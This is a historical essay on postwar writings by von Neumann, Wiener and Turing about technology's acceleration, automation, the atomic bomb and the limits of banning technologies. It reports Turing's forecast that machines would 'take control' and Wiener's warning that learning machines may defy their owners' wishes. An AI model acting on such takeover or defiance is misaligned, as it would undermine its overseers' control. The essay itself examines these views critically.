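# Early statements on accelerating technology and human–machine cooperation, and how AI risk writing has read them

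## Computers, automation and the atomic bomb after 1945

Between 1945 and the mid-1960s, a few mathematicians and engineers and one psychologist wrote about where technology was heading and how it would affect human affairs. They were John von Neumann, Norbert Wiener, Alan Turing, J. C. R. Licklider, Arthur Samuel, Stanislaw Ulam and I. J. Good. Most of their writing on the subject is brief and scattered across magazine articles, lectures, technical papers and one obituary. The literature on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), which dates mostly from the 1990s onwards, has drawn on these texts for forecasts and warnings.

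Three questions recur in these early statements. The first is how fast technology would advance, and in particular whether its progress was accelerating. The second is whether anyone could prevent the harmful consequences of a discovery once the knowledge existed. The third is how people and machines should work together, and what people should keep for themselves when a machine can do part of their thinking. All three arose when the computer, automatic control and the atomic bomb had appeared within a few years of one another.

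### What a computer was

Electronic computers of the late 1940s were room-sized machines built from vacuum tubes, which switch electric current without moving parts and so work far faster than the relays of a telephone exchange. ENIAC, which the University of Pennsylvania built for the US Army, went into service in 1946 and contained 17,468 tubes. In *A Survey of Domestic Electronic Digital Computing Systems*, Weik (1955) compiled the characteristics of 84 systems for the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories, where ENIAC ran. By Weik's figures, ENIAC drew 174 kilowatts, filled 1,800 square feet and cost about $750,000. It could do 5,000 additions of ten-digit numbers a second, but its tubes could hold only twenty such numbers at a time. A magnetic store added later held another hundred.

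ENIAC's first users set up each new problem by plugging in cables and turning switches. The stored-program machines that followed kept their instructions, coded as digits, in the same memory as the numbers and carried them out one after another. Users could change the task by loading new instructions, so the same computer could calculate a firing table and then a payroll. A program could also alter its own instructions as it ran. Von Neumann did much to develop this design, though ENIAC's engineers, J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, also claimed the idea. Von Neumann's friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, saw his influence in the machines' logical plan, the role of their memory and the choice of their basic instructions.

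The UNIVAC was one of the computers a business could buy. The first went to the US Census Bureau in March 1951. According to Weik's survey, it had 5,400 tubes, weighed nearly 30,000 pounds and held 1,000 "words" of twelve characters in its main memory. It sold for $950,000 or rented for $16,200 a month for one 40-hour shift a week. Sperry Rand, the manufacturer, had produced 22. The buyers included the Air Force, the Atomic Energy Commission, General Electric and a few steel, insurance and power companies.

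Few people who had a problem for such a machine ever touched it. Staff typed the program and data onto magnetic tape at separate keyboards, and operators mounted the tapes and ran the jobs in turn. The computer wrote its answers onto another tape, and a separate machine printed them. This method, called batch processing, kept an expensive computer busy, but users might wait until the next day to discover that one mistyped instruction had spoiled the run. Exceptions included the special-purpose system American Airlines used to keep count of available seats and, later, the SAGE air-defence network and time-sharing, in which several people use one computer at once.

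In June 1955, von Neumann described the computers of the day to general readers in *Can We Survive Technology?*, an article for the business magazine *Fortune*. He wrote that machines with up to 10,000 tubes performed "many millions of regulated, preplanned actions per second" and made only a few errors per day or week. The figure makes sense if an "action" is one of the small electrical steps that make up an addition. The UNIVAC's circuits ran at 2.25 million pulses a second, but each addition took 120 millionths of a second, or about 8,000 additions a second, so he cannot have been counting additions.

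On errors he was a little generous. Weik recorded an average of 5.6 hours between errors for ENIAC and 8 hours for its successor EDVAC, which comes to three or four errors in a full day's running. One UNIVAC, at the Atomic Energy Commission's laboratory in Livermore, averaged 8.7 hours, but the Army Map Service reckoned on about 45 minutes for its own and blamed the tapes. (Weik warned that such figures involved a good deal of guesswork.)

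Ulam recalled a calculation for the Los Alamos weapons laboratory that took more than a billion elementary operations to answer one yes-or-no question, whether a thermonuclear reaction would spread through its fuel. At the UNIVAC's speed, a billion additions alone would take about 33 hours, several times the machine's expected running time between errors. When Ulam and von Neumann first sketched a calculation of this kind, von Neumann guessed that it would need more arithmetic than the human race had done so far. They then worked out that the world's schoolchildren did more multiplications in a few years than the calculation required.

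In *Defense in Atomic War*, a short piece on weapons research, von Neumann estimated that the overall capacity of computers had "nearly doubled every year" since 1945. This is exponential growth, and ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, which gives the thousandfold gain over ten years that he called astounding. He qualified the estimate with "probably" and did not explain how he measured capacity. Computers also became less scarce during the period. The Ballistic Research Laboratories' *Analysis and Trends* (1961) reported that industry had by then mass-produced several thousand large systems, though for most of the period only institutions could own a computer.

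### Feedback, automation and cybernetics

Much of the early discussion was about control more than calculation. Von Neumann traced automatic control back to James Watt's steam engine and its governor, which regulates the engine's speed without an operator and is still the easiest way to understand feedback. The engine turns a spindle from which two heavy balls hang on hinged arms. If the engine runs too fast, the balls swing outwards and rise, pulling a linkage that partly closes the steam valve. Less steam reaches the cylinder, and the engine slows. If it slows too much, the balls drop and the valve opens again.

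Feedback is the use of information about an action's results to correct the next action. A thermostat does this with temperature, as a governor does with an engine's speed. A heater on a clock timer is automatic but has no feedback, because it switches on at six whether the room is cold or hot. Feedback does not guarantee steadiness. If the correction comes late or is too strong, the engine overshoots, the governor corrects too far the other way, and the speed swings up and down instead of settling.

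Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), came to the subject while working on aiming anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War. A shell takes many seconds to reach a bomber, so the aiming device has to predict the aircraft's position from its track, compare the prediction with the next observation and correct itself. The philosopher Terrell Ward Bynum, in *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, describes how a new science of such systems grew out of this work. Wiener named it cybernetics and defined it in the subtitle of his 1948 book as control and communication in the animal and the machine. He thought that one theory could cover both animals and machines, since a hand reaching for a cup also depends on continuous feedback about how far it still has to go.

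Automation, a word that came into use in the American car industry in the late 1940s, is the use of self-regulating machinery for work that had needed human attention or judgment. A governor replaces one narrow piece of attention, but Wiener saw that a computer could replace much more because it could take its input directly from instruments instead of from a clerk typing numbers. In the passages that Bynum quotes, he pictured photoelectric cells and thermometers sending readings to the computer, which would act as a kind of central nervous system and send commands to motors. A factory could then run its own production line and check the quality of its output. Von Neumann similarly wrote that improvements in control are essentially improvements in communicating information within an organisation or a mechanism.

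### The bomb and the question of prevention

Scientists had worried about the uses of their work before 1945, but the atomic bomb gave them a concrete reason to. Physicists discovered fission just before the war, and within seven years weapons based on it had destroyed two cities. Some of the people who built the bomb recognised the problem before the first test. In June 1945 a seven-member committee at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, sent the Secretary of War what became known as the Franck Report, after the committee's chairman, the physicist James Franck. Leo Szilard and Glenn Seaborg were also members.

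In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) wrote that the only reason to treat nuclear power differently from other developments in physics was its possible use for political pressure in peace and sudden destruction in war. They did not expect secrecy to keep the bomb in American hands for more than a few years, because scientists in other countries already knew the basic facts. They expected an arms race to follow unless governments set up effective international control. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) notes in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* that they also opposed using the bomb on an inhabited city and proposed a demonstration first.

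The government did not take that advice. The forecast about secrecy proved right when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Scientists could sometimes foresee the consequences of their research accurately, but foresight gave them little power to change them. If any competent laboratory could discover the relevant facts of nature, one group's restraint would only delay the outcome, and lasting control would require agreements between states. Later arguments about whether anyone can halt a dangerous technology start from this problem.

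The equations for the implosion in an atomic bomb, in which explosives squeeze a core of nuclear fuel until it can sustain a chain reaction, could not be solved with pen and paper, and Ulam says that computing machines "appeared as a necessary aid" for this work. Wiener saw a moral parallel between computers and the bomb. He wrote in 1948 that, long before Nagasaki, it had struck him that the fast computer joined to automatic control was ["another social potentiality of unheard-of importance for good and for evil"](Bynum).

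### Who the authors were

Almost all of these men had done military work, and several never stopped. Von Neumann, born in Budapest in 1903, was a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. He advised Los Alamos from 1943, helped design the implosion bomb, chaired a committee on intercontinental missiles and joined the Atomic Energy Commission after his nomination in October 1954. He was one of the officials in charge of technology when he asked in print whether humanity could survive it. Ulam thought von Neumann's political forecasts before and during the war were amazingly good, but added that he was wrong after 1945, when he considered another calamity extremely likely and almost immediate. Von Neumann died in February 1957.

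Ulam was a Polish-born mathematician who first came to the United States in 1935 at von Neumann's invitation. At Los Alamos he worked on nuclear weapons and, with von Neumann, on ways of using random sampling to solve physical problems by computer. Wiener, by contrast, refused further military work after the war, and he took his concerns about automatic factories to union leaders, managers and policy makers.

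Turing and Good were British and had met while breaking German ciphers at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. Turing had described a universal computing machine on paper in 1936. He led the work to break the German navy's Enigma messages at Bletchley, and from 1948 he worked with the computer at the University of Manchester. Good, a mathematician and statistician, joined him in 1941 and spent much of his later career in British government research, including more than a decade at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ.

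During the war, Licklider, a psychologist, studied how well aircrews could understand speech through noise. He then moved to MIT, and in 1962 he took charge of computing research at the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency. Samuel, an electrical engineer, had developed tubes for radar at Bell Telephone Laboratories. He joined IBM in 1949, where he wrote a program that learned to play checkers (draughts).

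### Before the name "artificial intelligence"

Several of the texts predate artificial intelligence, the field with which readers now associate them. The term "artificial intelligence" comes from a funding request dated 31 August 1955, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955). It proposed that ten men spend two months in the summer of 1956 testing the conjecture that every feature of intelligence could be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Its seven topics included language, networks of artificial neurons and "self-improvement". McCarthy and his colleagues granted that existing machines might be too slow and have too little memory to imitate the higher functions of the brain, but they thought the main obstacle was their own inability to write programs that made full use of those machines.

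By August 1955, when a research proposal introduced the term "artificial intelligence", Wiener had published his main warnings about automation, Turing was dead, and von Neumann's *Fortune* article had been out for two months. That article gives more room to nuclear energy and climate control than to computers, and it uses "technology" to mean technology of every kind. Wiener's subject in 1948 was automatic control, which covers gun-aiming devices as well as machines that reason. Turing did write about machines that think, but he used other terms for the subject. Samuel's papers on learning and control, Licklider's on partnership with computers and Good's on machines more intelligent than their makers all date from 1959 or later, when the new field had a name and a few working programs.

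## Wiener and Turing on machines that take over judgment, 1947–1954

In January 1947 the *Atlantic Monthly* printed a letter in which Wiener refused to help with missile research. A scientist at an aircraft company had asked him for a paper he had written during the war for the National Defense Research Committee, which organised much of America's military science. In *A Scientist Rebels*, Wiener (1947) replied that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, giving out scientific information was "not a necessarily innocent act". He thought guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately, and that spreading knowledge of a weapon made its use practically certain. He did not expect to publish any more work that could do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

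Wiener's refusal was only a formality, because the paper belonged to the government and he admitted that the company could get it with enough effort. He wanted other scientists to see the letter and decide for themselves what to do in similar cases. In *Pure Science*, an article in the socialist paper *Labor Action*, Fenwick (1947) called the refusal honourable but "of limited utility", and thought that Wiener's critics had lower moral standards but better logic. Most of Wiener's scientific colleagues were offended or embarrassed, according to the historian Steve Heims, who introduced a later reprint of *The Human Use of Human Beings* (Wiener, 1950).

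### From the arm to the brain

Wiener worried about factories as well as weapons. *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* (Wiener, 1948), an extract from his book *Cybernetics*, compared two industrial revolutions. He argued that the first had devalued the human arm, because no American labourer with a pick and shovel could live on a wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel. The second would devalue the human brain, "at least in its simpler and more routine decisions".

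Wiener explained why a machine could make such decisions in an article that the *New York Times* commissioned in 1949 and never ran. According to the journalist John Markoff, who published excerpts in 2013, the paper's Sunday editor disliked the first draft and asked for a rewrite. The paper then wanted the first draft back to combine the two, but Wiener was travelling in Mexico and gave up on the article. The second draft lay in MIT's archives until a researcher found it in December 2012.

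In that draft Wiener started with arithmetic on paper. A person doing a long multiplication follows memorised tables and rules that leave no room for choice. An abacus replaces the pencil marks with beads, and a desk calculator builds the rules into its moving parts. An electronic computer, he wrote, differs from the desk calculator only in its speed and complexity. None of these machines replaces real thought, because the work was already routine when people did it. A computer in charge of an automatic factory would follow rules in the same way. Roughly speaking, a machine could do whatever people could do "in a clear and intelligible way". People would still have to do the programming, which engineers then called "taping".

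Wiener based his economic argument on a comparison with slavery. An employer who can get a task done by machine will not pay a person much more to do it. A machine does not need food or rent, so its cost can fall below what a person can live on, and then either the wage falls too or the job disappears. Wiener concluded that mechanical labour had most of the economic properties of slave labour, without the cruelty, and that anyone who competed with it had to accept a slave's conditions. He thought skilled scientists and administrators might survive the second industrial revolution, as skilled carpenters and dressmakers had to some degree survived the first, but the average person would have nothing to sell "that it is worth anyone's money to buy".

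That conclusion does not follow from the rest of Wiener's argument. The steam shovel replaced much digging by hand, but labourers could find other work. Most people would have nothing to sell only if machines took over routine tasks faster than the economy created new ones that people did better, and Wiener's comparison with slave labour does not show that this would happen. He also allowed large exceptions in the revised edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings*. He thought some businesses were too small to bear the cost of automatic machinery, and some work was so varied that almost every job would need a new program. He did not expect such machinery in the corner grocery or garage, and he thought weather, distance and mixed crops would partly protect farm labourers.

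Wiener was more convincing about why nobody in business would hold back. He expected companies to install the machines wherever they saw an immediate profit, whatever the damage later, because an industrialist could take the profit and leave the business before the crash. He thought the resulting unemployment would make the depression of the 1930s seem "a pleasant joke".

### Ten to twenty years

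In August 1949, Wiener wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers. A large corporation had asked Wiener whether it should go into making automatic controls, and he had turned it down. Wiener (1949), in *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*, guessed that a critical situation was bound to arise in "some ten to twenty years". He thought large-scale unemployment might come within two years if a war took workers into the armed services and their employers had to replace them at once.

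A year later, Wiener repeated his estimate of ten to twenty years in the Brooklyn Daily Eagle (1950), which reported his views just before *The Human Use of Human Beings* came out. This time he thought that war with Russia would bring the automatic age into "full swing within less than five years". His earlier war estimate was for the start of mass unemployment, while this one was for the general use of automatic factories. In both, he assumed that the main obstacle was effort. He had written in *Cybernetics* that how soon the automatic factory arrived depended only on the country's willingness to work on it as hard as it had worked on radar.

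In 1969, twenty years after Wiener's letter to Reuther, unemployment in the United States averaged 3.5%. American factories kept adding workers, with interruptions, until 1979. Wiener's war forecast is harder to judge because the war he had in mind never came. But the Korean War, which began two months before his book appeared, did draw men out of the labour market. By 1953 unemployment was about 3%, and the shortage of workers had not led to factories without employees.

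Wiener thought events were proving him right. In the preface to the second edition of *Cybernetics*, he wrote that the dangers he had warned of "have risen well above the horizon", and in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) he called unemployment from automation "no longer conjectural". According to *Norbert Wiener (1894–1964)*, an undated online note on his work, automation has not yet caused mass unemployment.

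Wiener predicted the direction of change better than its timing. Manufacturing employed about 19.5 million Americans at its peak in 1979 and fewer than 13 million in 2025, though imports account for part of the fall. His ranking of jobs by how safe they were from automation has proved less accurate. By 2026 language models were writing software and drafting reports, which is closer to the work of his skilled scientist than to a factory hand's. It is still unclear whether this will lead to the unemployment he feared.

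### What Wiener thought could prevent the harm

In 1947 Wiener did not believe that scientists could suppress the new machines. The techniques "belong to the age", he wrote in *Cybernetics*, and if the more scrupulous engineers gave them up, the most irresponsible and venal ones would develop them instead. The same difficulty had made his refusal over missiles largely symbolic. He thought scientists could still make sure that a large public understood what was coming, and could keep their own work to fields such as physiology, far from war and exploitation. He had "a very slight hope" that a better understanding of people and society might outweigh what cybernetics did to concentrate power.

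Wiener also looked for a group with an interest in opposing employers. Before *Cybernetics* was published, he talked to one or two senior people in the Congress of Industrial Organizations, the federation that included the car workers' union. They listened sympathetically, but the effort went no further. They agreed with him that union officials knew wage disputes and shop stewardship well but were unprepared for larger questions about the future of work.

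Wiener thought Reuther was a better prospect. He suggested that the union get ahead of the corporations by helping to make the machines and securing the profits for an organisation that served labour. If Reuther preferred to suppress the ideas, Wiener would support that too, though he warned that his silence would not stop others from having the same ideas. If the union was not interested, he would have to look for an employer with a decent labour policy, but he admitted that he knew of none both honest enough to trust with the machines and strong enough to keep control of them.

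Wiener thought none of this would be enough while the market alone decided what the machines were for. He wanted a society "based on human values other than buying or selling", which he said would take a good deal of planning and struggle. He did not describe its institutions in that passage. By 1954 he was a little more hopeful. In the revised edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he reported that he had taken part in two large meetings with business managers and was delighted that many of them recognised the dangers and their own obligations. Heims notes that this edition was also less political than the first, and that its closing pages had lost most of their attack on American capitalism and anti-communism. Quotations from the book can therefore give a different impression of Wiener depending on the edition.

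Wiener thought that repetitive factory work was deadly dull and that losing it might, in the long run, give people the leisure to develop fully. But in *Cybernetics* he said he did not know whether relieving people of menial tasks would be good for them, and he later remarked that the new leisure might produce results as trivial as most of radio and the movies. Bynum connects the hope to Wiener's view of human nature. An ant's body limits what it can learn, while a person can spend half a lifetime learning, so a good life uses this capacity. Wiener therefore thought a just society must leave each person free to develop "the full measure of the human possibilities embodied in him". His phrase the "inhuman use of human beings" referred, among other things, to organisations in which orders come down from above and nothing goes back up.

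### Machines that grant wishes

In the unpublished 1949 article, Wiener also warned that a machine carries out the request people make, which may not be "what we ought to ask". This problem would remain even in a society with fair wages. He illustrated this with "The Monkey's Paw", a story by W. W. Jacobs in which a father wishes for money and receives it as compensation for his son's death at a factory. The father gets what he asked for, but his wish left out everything else he cared about.

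By 1954 Wiener had distinguished two dangers in decision-making machines. A machine that cannot learn will be completely literal-minded, so its owners need to examine the rules it follows before they rely on it. A machine that can learn may stop following those rules, and its decisions may differ from the ones its owners would have made. Wiener compared this second kind to the genie in the bottle. He had warned in 1949 that every degree of independence given to a machine is "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes", and he developed the point in a 1960 article with examples from game-playing programs.

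Wiener argued that people who hand decisions to machines have to know what they want. He called this "know-what", to distinguish it from the know-how that Americans prided themselves on. He gave the example of an engineer who bought an expensive player piano because the mechanism fascinated him, though he had no particular interest in the music. Wiener also counted armies, laboratories and corporations as machines when they used people as cogs, and he held that handing a decision to one of them did not relieve anybody of responsibility for it.

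### Turing's forecasts

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began much as Wiener did, by comparing the digital computer to a human clerk who calculates by fixed rules and "has no authority to deviate from them". But he did not think machines would be limited to routine work. With enough storage and speed and the right program, a digital computer can imitate any other machine that moves in separate steps from one definite state to another. Turing therefore asked whether a suitable program could let a computer converse like a person.

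Turing's test was the imitation game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing proposed putting a computer in the man's place to see whether the interrogator guessed wrong as often as before. He granted that a machine might think in a way unlike a person's and do badly at the game, so failure would not prove much.

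Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers with a storage capacity of about 10<sup>9</sup> would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. He measured capacity in binary digits, so the figure is 125 megabytes, about 6,000 times the capacity of the Manchester computer. The standard is modest, since interrogators would have to be wrong only three times in ten, and random guessing would make them wrong half the time.

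By 2000 an ordinary personal computer could store far more than the 125 megabytes Turing had allowed, but programs that met his standard took about 25 years longer. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, reported five-minute tests in which each interrogator messaged a person and a program at the same time. When GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI, was told to adopt a human persona, interrogators picked it as the human 73% of the time. They were therefore right 27% of the time, far below Turing's limit of 70%. Llama 3.1, from Meta, also met his standard, as interrogators picked it as the human 56% of the time. The version tested has 405 billion adjustable numbers, which at 16 binary digits each take up about 6,500 times the storage he had allowed. His estimate was much too low for this way of building a program, though another way may need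 less.

Turing also expected that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". People now speak of chatbots thinking every day, but many others still disagree that they do.

### Butler and the machines that take control

Turing (1951) gave the talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* for *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester. He expected opposition from intellectuals who feared for their jobs, but thought they were probably mistaken, because they would have plenty to do in keeping up with the machines. He predicted that once machines had begun to think, they would soon outstrip people, and that they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. At some stage, he said, we should have to "expect the machines to take control", as in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*.

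Butler was an English writer who had moved to New Zealand in 1859 and read Darwin's *Origin of Species* soon after arriving. According to Taylor and Dorin, who have written on the history of self-reproducing machines, he published a letter, "Darwin Among the Machines", in the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* on 13 June 1863, under the name Cellarius. He observed how quickly machinery had developed and treated it as if it were evolving like a living species. He argued that people, by tending and improving machines, were gradually becoming their servants. In his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), he imagined a country that had destroyed its machines for this reason.

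Wiener also used Butler, but for a different purpose. In *Cybernetics* he said that automatic control had turned the dominance of machines, which Butler had described metaphorically, into an immediate problem, meaning a problem in the labour market. In 1954 he took Butler's point to be that machines unable to act for themselves could still conquer people by using people as their organs. He thought the danger came from what people did with machines, and he treated Butler's statements as figures of speech more than science. In Turing's account, by contrast, machines would take control because they were more intelligent than people.

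Turing did not think machines would take control soon. In 1951 radio remarks quoted in *Mocking AI Panic*, he called the prospect "remote" but "not astronomically remote", and said that if it came at all, it would almost certainly be within the next millennium. No machine has yet taken control in his sense, but this is weak evidence against him because only 75 of those thousand years have passed.

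## Von Neumann's "Can We Survive Technology?", 1955

Turing allowed up to a thousand years for machines to take control. Four years later von Neumann looked only twenty-five years ahead, and he was not worried about thinking machines. He was writing for a *Fortune* series in which prominent Americans described the country as it might be in 1980. The magazine collected the articles in a book, *The Fabulous Future*. Other contributors included Chief Justice Earl Warren, the trade union leader George Meany and David Sarnoff, chairman of the electronics company RCA. Most were cheerful. Adlai Stevenson, who had run for president in 1952 and was about to run again, spoke of "the most extraordinary growth any nation or civilization has ever experienced", a line that the Los Angeles Times reprinted in *Utopia lost*.

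Von Neumann gave one part of his article the heading "Awful and more awful". The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg (2025), in *Americans to Celebrate*, singles out the article as the contribution that differed from the rest. *Fortune*'s editors had also noticed the difference, and in a note above the article they credited von Neumann with "constructive pessimism" and assured readers that it did not hamper his creativity.

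### Running out of room

Von Neumann thought the industrial revolution had always consisted of cheaper energy, easier control and faster communication. Each made the other two more effective, and together they sped up every large undertaking, from manufacturing to migration. He thought people had mostly used the extra speed to do larger things in the same time, rather than the same things in less time, because human habits and reaction times set the pace of most activities and machines had not changed those.

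Suppose a merchant can manage his branches only if he hears from each once a week. If the reports travel by horse, the branches have to be within a few hundred miles. With the telegraph, he still reads his reports once a week, but the branches can be on another continent.

Von Neumann called this expansion a safety factor. From the mid-eighteenth century to the early twentieth, new territory and larger political units had absorbed the tensions that technology created. That could continue only while there was room to expand, and he believed technology had now reached, or very nearly reached, the limit of the earth's size. He therefore blamed the crisis on technology's relation to the earth's geography and political organisation rather than on accidents or human error.

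Von Neumann's evidence was mostly military. He argued that by 1940 even the larger countries of western Europe were too small to survive a major defeat, and only Russia had enough land to retreat into. Since then, aircraft alone might have made Russia too small as well, and nuclear weapons had completed the process. He wrote that existing nations would soon be as unstable in war as a nation the size of Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900.

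The military examples also show a second danger, which does not fit von Neumann's view that human reaction time sets the pace of events. A nuclear attack covers a wider area, but it can also be over before the defenders have worked out what to do. Von Neumann wrote in the article that minor inventions in nuclear weapons could decide a war before anyone devised a countermeasure. In "Defense in Atomic War" he said that defenders would have to counter an enemy's tricks "almost at the very instant they occur", which people are too slow to do. He did not separate this problem from the shortage of space, and a larger planet would only partly have solved it.

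He also took acceleration for granted, writing that "technological evolution is still accelerating" without offering a measurement or a curve. The word "singularity" does not appear in the article, though Ulam later reported it from a conversation with von Neumann.

### Energy, automation, communication and climate

Von Neumann began his survey of coming technologies with nuclear power. He thought reactors were close to competing with coal and oil in the United States and might already do so in countries where fuel cost more. Existing reactors split heavy atoms, which he noted is not how nature normally releases nuclear energy, and he expected industry to turn to more abundant sources in the long run. He wrote that energy "may be free" in a few decades, with coal and oil used mainly as raw materials for chemicals.

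Von Neumann wrote that automation would develop quickly whatever happened in nuclear physics. He had no doubt that computers would control industrial processes and take part in economic planning, and he called progress in control "explosive". Progress in transport had been steadier, though he thought unlimited energy would speed it up.

Von Neumann wrote most about the climate. Nobody can change how much energy the sun sends to the earth, but he thought fairly small influences could change how much of it the earth keeps, and the climate depends on that share. He wrote that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit. Dust from the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa reflected sunlight for about three years. He estimated that if the dust had stayed up for fifteen years, it might have cooled the world by six degrees, and that five such eruptions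 would probably have done the same. By comparison, he wrote, the last ice age was only fifteen degrees colder than the present.

People could produce such effects on purpose. Ice persists partly because it reflects sunlight, so a microscopically thin layer of coloured material spread over an ice field would make it absorb more heat and melt. Von Neumann estimated that this would cost about as much as building a railway system. The main difficulty was predicting the results, and he believed that meteorologists would soon know enough to do so. He had some grounds for confidence, since in 1950 he and his colleagues had used ENIAC to make the first weather forecasts by computer.

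Von Neumann saw two features in most of these developments. First, their effects could reach from any point on earth to any other, so work in the Arctic might change the weather in temperate countries. Second, the knowledge that made them useful also made them dangerous. Anyone who understood the atmosphere well enough to prevent a hurricane would know a good deal about how to wage war with the weather. He concluded that the danger came from technological power itself, not from the "particular perverse destructiveness of one particular invention", and that the more useful a technique could be, the more it could upset relations between states.

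That last claim fits his own examples better than technology in general. Vaccines have saved an enormous number of lives and threaten very few, while nerve gas is extremely dangerous and has almost no peaceful use. Usefulness and danger are most closely linked in technologies that release large amounts of energy or act on something everyone shares, such as the atmosphere.

### Three arguments against banning a technology

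If the danger comes from power itself, a ban on the worst inventions cannot remove it. Von Neumann called such a ban a "pseudosolution" and gave three arguments against it, about knowledge, enforcement and culture.

Von Neumann argued that the parts of science and technology depend on one another too closely for anyone to remove a single branch. In the long run, only ending all technological progress would be enough to stop the dangerous parts. Even in the short run, nobody could "separate the lions from the lambs", meaning harmful techniques from useful ones. His evidence was military secrecy, where officials had worked hard to keep secret research apart from open research and the separation had lasted perhaps five years. He thought a division between useful and harmful subjects would probably break down within ten. A government may gain a lot from keeping a secret for a few years, but a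 ban on a dangerous technology has to last.

Half a decade was a good estimate for a determined superpower. The Soviet Union matched the American atomic bomb in four years and the hydrogen bomb in three, testing a full-scale one in November 1955, five months after the article came out. But besides knowledge, a nuclear weapon requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Making either usually takes large plants, which inspectors and spy satellites have a fair chance of finding. Textbooks have explained the principle of the bomb for decades, and most countries still do not have one. Von Neumann was right that governments cannot confine knowledge for long, but they may still be able to confine a weapon if making it takes a scarce material.

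Von Neumann argued that a state could gain an advantage by breaking a ban, because forbidden techniques have military value and are closely related to permitted ones. A ban would therefore need worldwide enforcement. An authority strong enough to provide it could exist only if governments had already solved their international problems, and by then the ban would hardly be necessary.

Von Neumann assumed that a ban needs a single enforcer above all states and has to work almost perfectly. Rivals can sometimes hold each other to an agreement without an enforcer, provided each can detect cheating early enough to respond. Early detection is easier when cheating takes years and a large factory than when a few people can do it in an ordinary laboratory. His argument is therefore weaker for technologies that are easier to monitor, such as nuclear weapons.

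Von Neumann thought his argument about culture was the most important. Prohibiting invention would be "contrary to the whole ethos of the industrial age". People might accept a ban if the disasters they feared had already happened and they had lost all faith in technological civilisation. But he observed that the world wars had not destroyed that faith, and that industry had recovered with remarkable energy even in the places that suffered most.

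This argument is convincing against a ban on invention in general, but much less so against narrow bans, which governments have often imposed without turning against industrial life. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, for instance, they phased out chlorofluorocarbons, ozone-damaging chemicals that manufacturers had used in refrigerators and spray cans. Manufacturers could find substitutes, so nobody had to give up refrigerators. A ban on something with no substitute and great military value would meet far more resistance.

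None of the three arguments deals with delay. Von Neumann considered only a lasting ban and rejected it because it would eventually fail. Yet he also attributed the crisis to "the rapidity of progress" and asked whether people could adjust to it quickly enough. If speed is the problem, a ban that fails after ten years may still be worth having, because it gives governments ten more years to adjust. He had allowed that even a few years' gain could matter in military secrecy. *Can We Survive Technology by John von Neumann*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a related objection. It disagrees with von Neumann's apparent view that "differential technological development", which means developing protective technologies sooner and dangerous ones later, is doomed.

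### The non-proliferation treaty of 1968

Two later treaties cover technologies that von Neumann discussed. One, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. The five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 may keep their weapons but must negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and let international inspectors check their nuclear materials. In return, they may develop peaceful nuclear energy with help from other members.

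The treaty has 191 member states, according to Việt Nam News' *11th NPT Review Conference under Việt Nam’s presidency concludes* (2026). Israel, India and Pakistan never joined. North Korea joined, but announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The world's nine nuclear-armed states held 12,241 warheads in January 2025, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). Russia and the United States owned about 90 per cent of them.

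Nine nuclear powers is fewer than people expected at the time. In March 1963 President Kennedy told reporters he could imagine fifteen to twenty-five in the 1970s. Since 1968, at most four states have joined the original five and kept their weapons, and South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Inspections, alliances and pressure from the superpowers were enough to keep most countries out, without a world government and without those countries first settling their international problems. On this evidence, von Neumann overestimated how much authority it takes to restrict a technology usefully.

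It is hard to say how much of the credit belongs to the treaty. Bombs are expensive, many countries were protected by an American or Soviet guarantee, and some governments might never have wanted nuclear weapons anyway. The treaty is also much weaker than the kind of ban von Neumann rejected, because it let the five states that had the weapons keep them and it encourages the spread of nuclear technology for power stations. North Korea's bomb is an example of the gains from infringement he had described. If a single nuclear war could destroy a civilisation, limiting the number of nuclear powers to nine may not be safe enough.

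The treaty's members still face von Neumann's problem of separating useful technology from harmful technology. A plant that enriches uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb, so inspectors have to judge what a government intends as well as what it has built. The members met for four weeks in the spring of 2026 to review the treaty and, for the third review in a row, could not agree on a final document. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes the deadlock to a single regional issue, Iran. Geo News reported that the negotiators had already removed a reference to Iran's "non-compliance" from the draft. They still disagreed about a sentence saying that Iran must never develop nuclear weapons. They had also dropped a direct call for the United States and Russia to replace New START, the treaty that limited their arsenals until it expired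 in February. The NPT remains in force, and its members will review it again in 2031.

### The 1977 ban on environmental warfare

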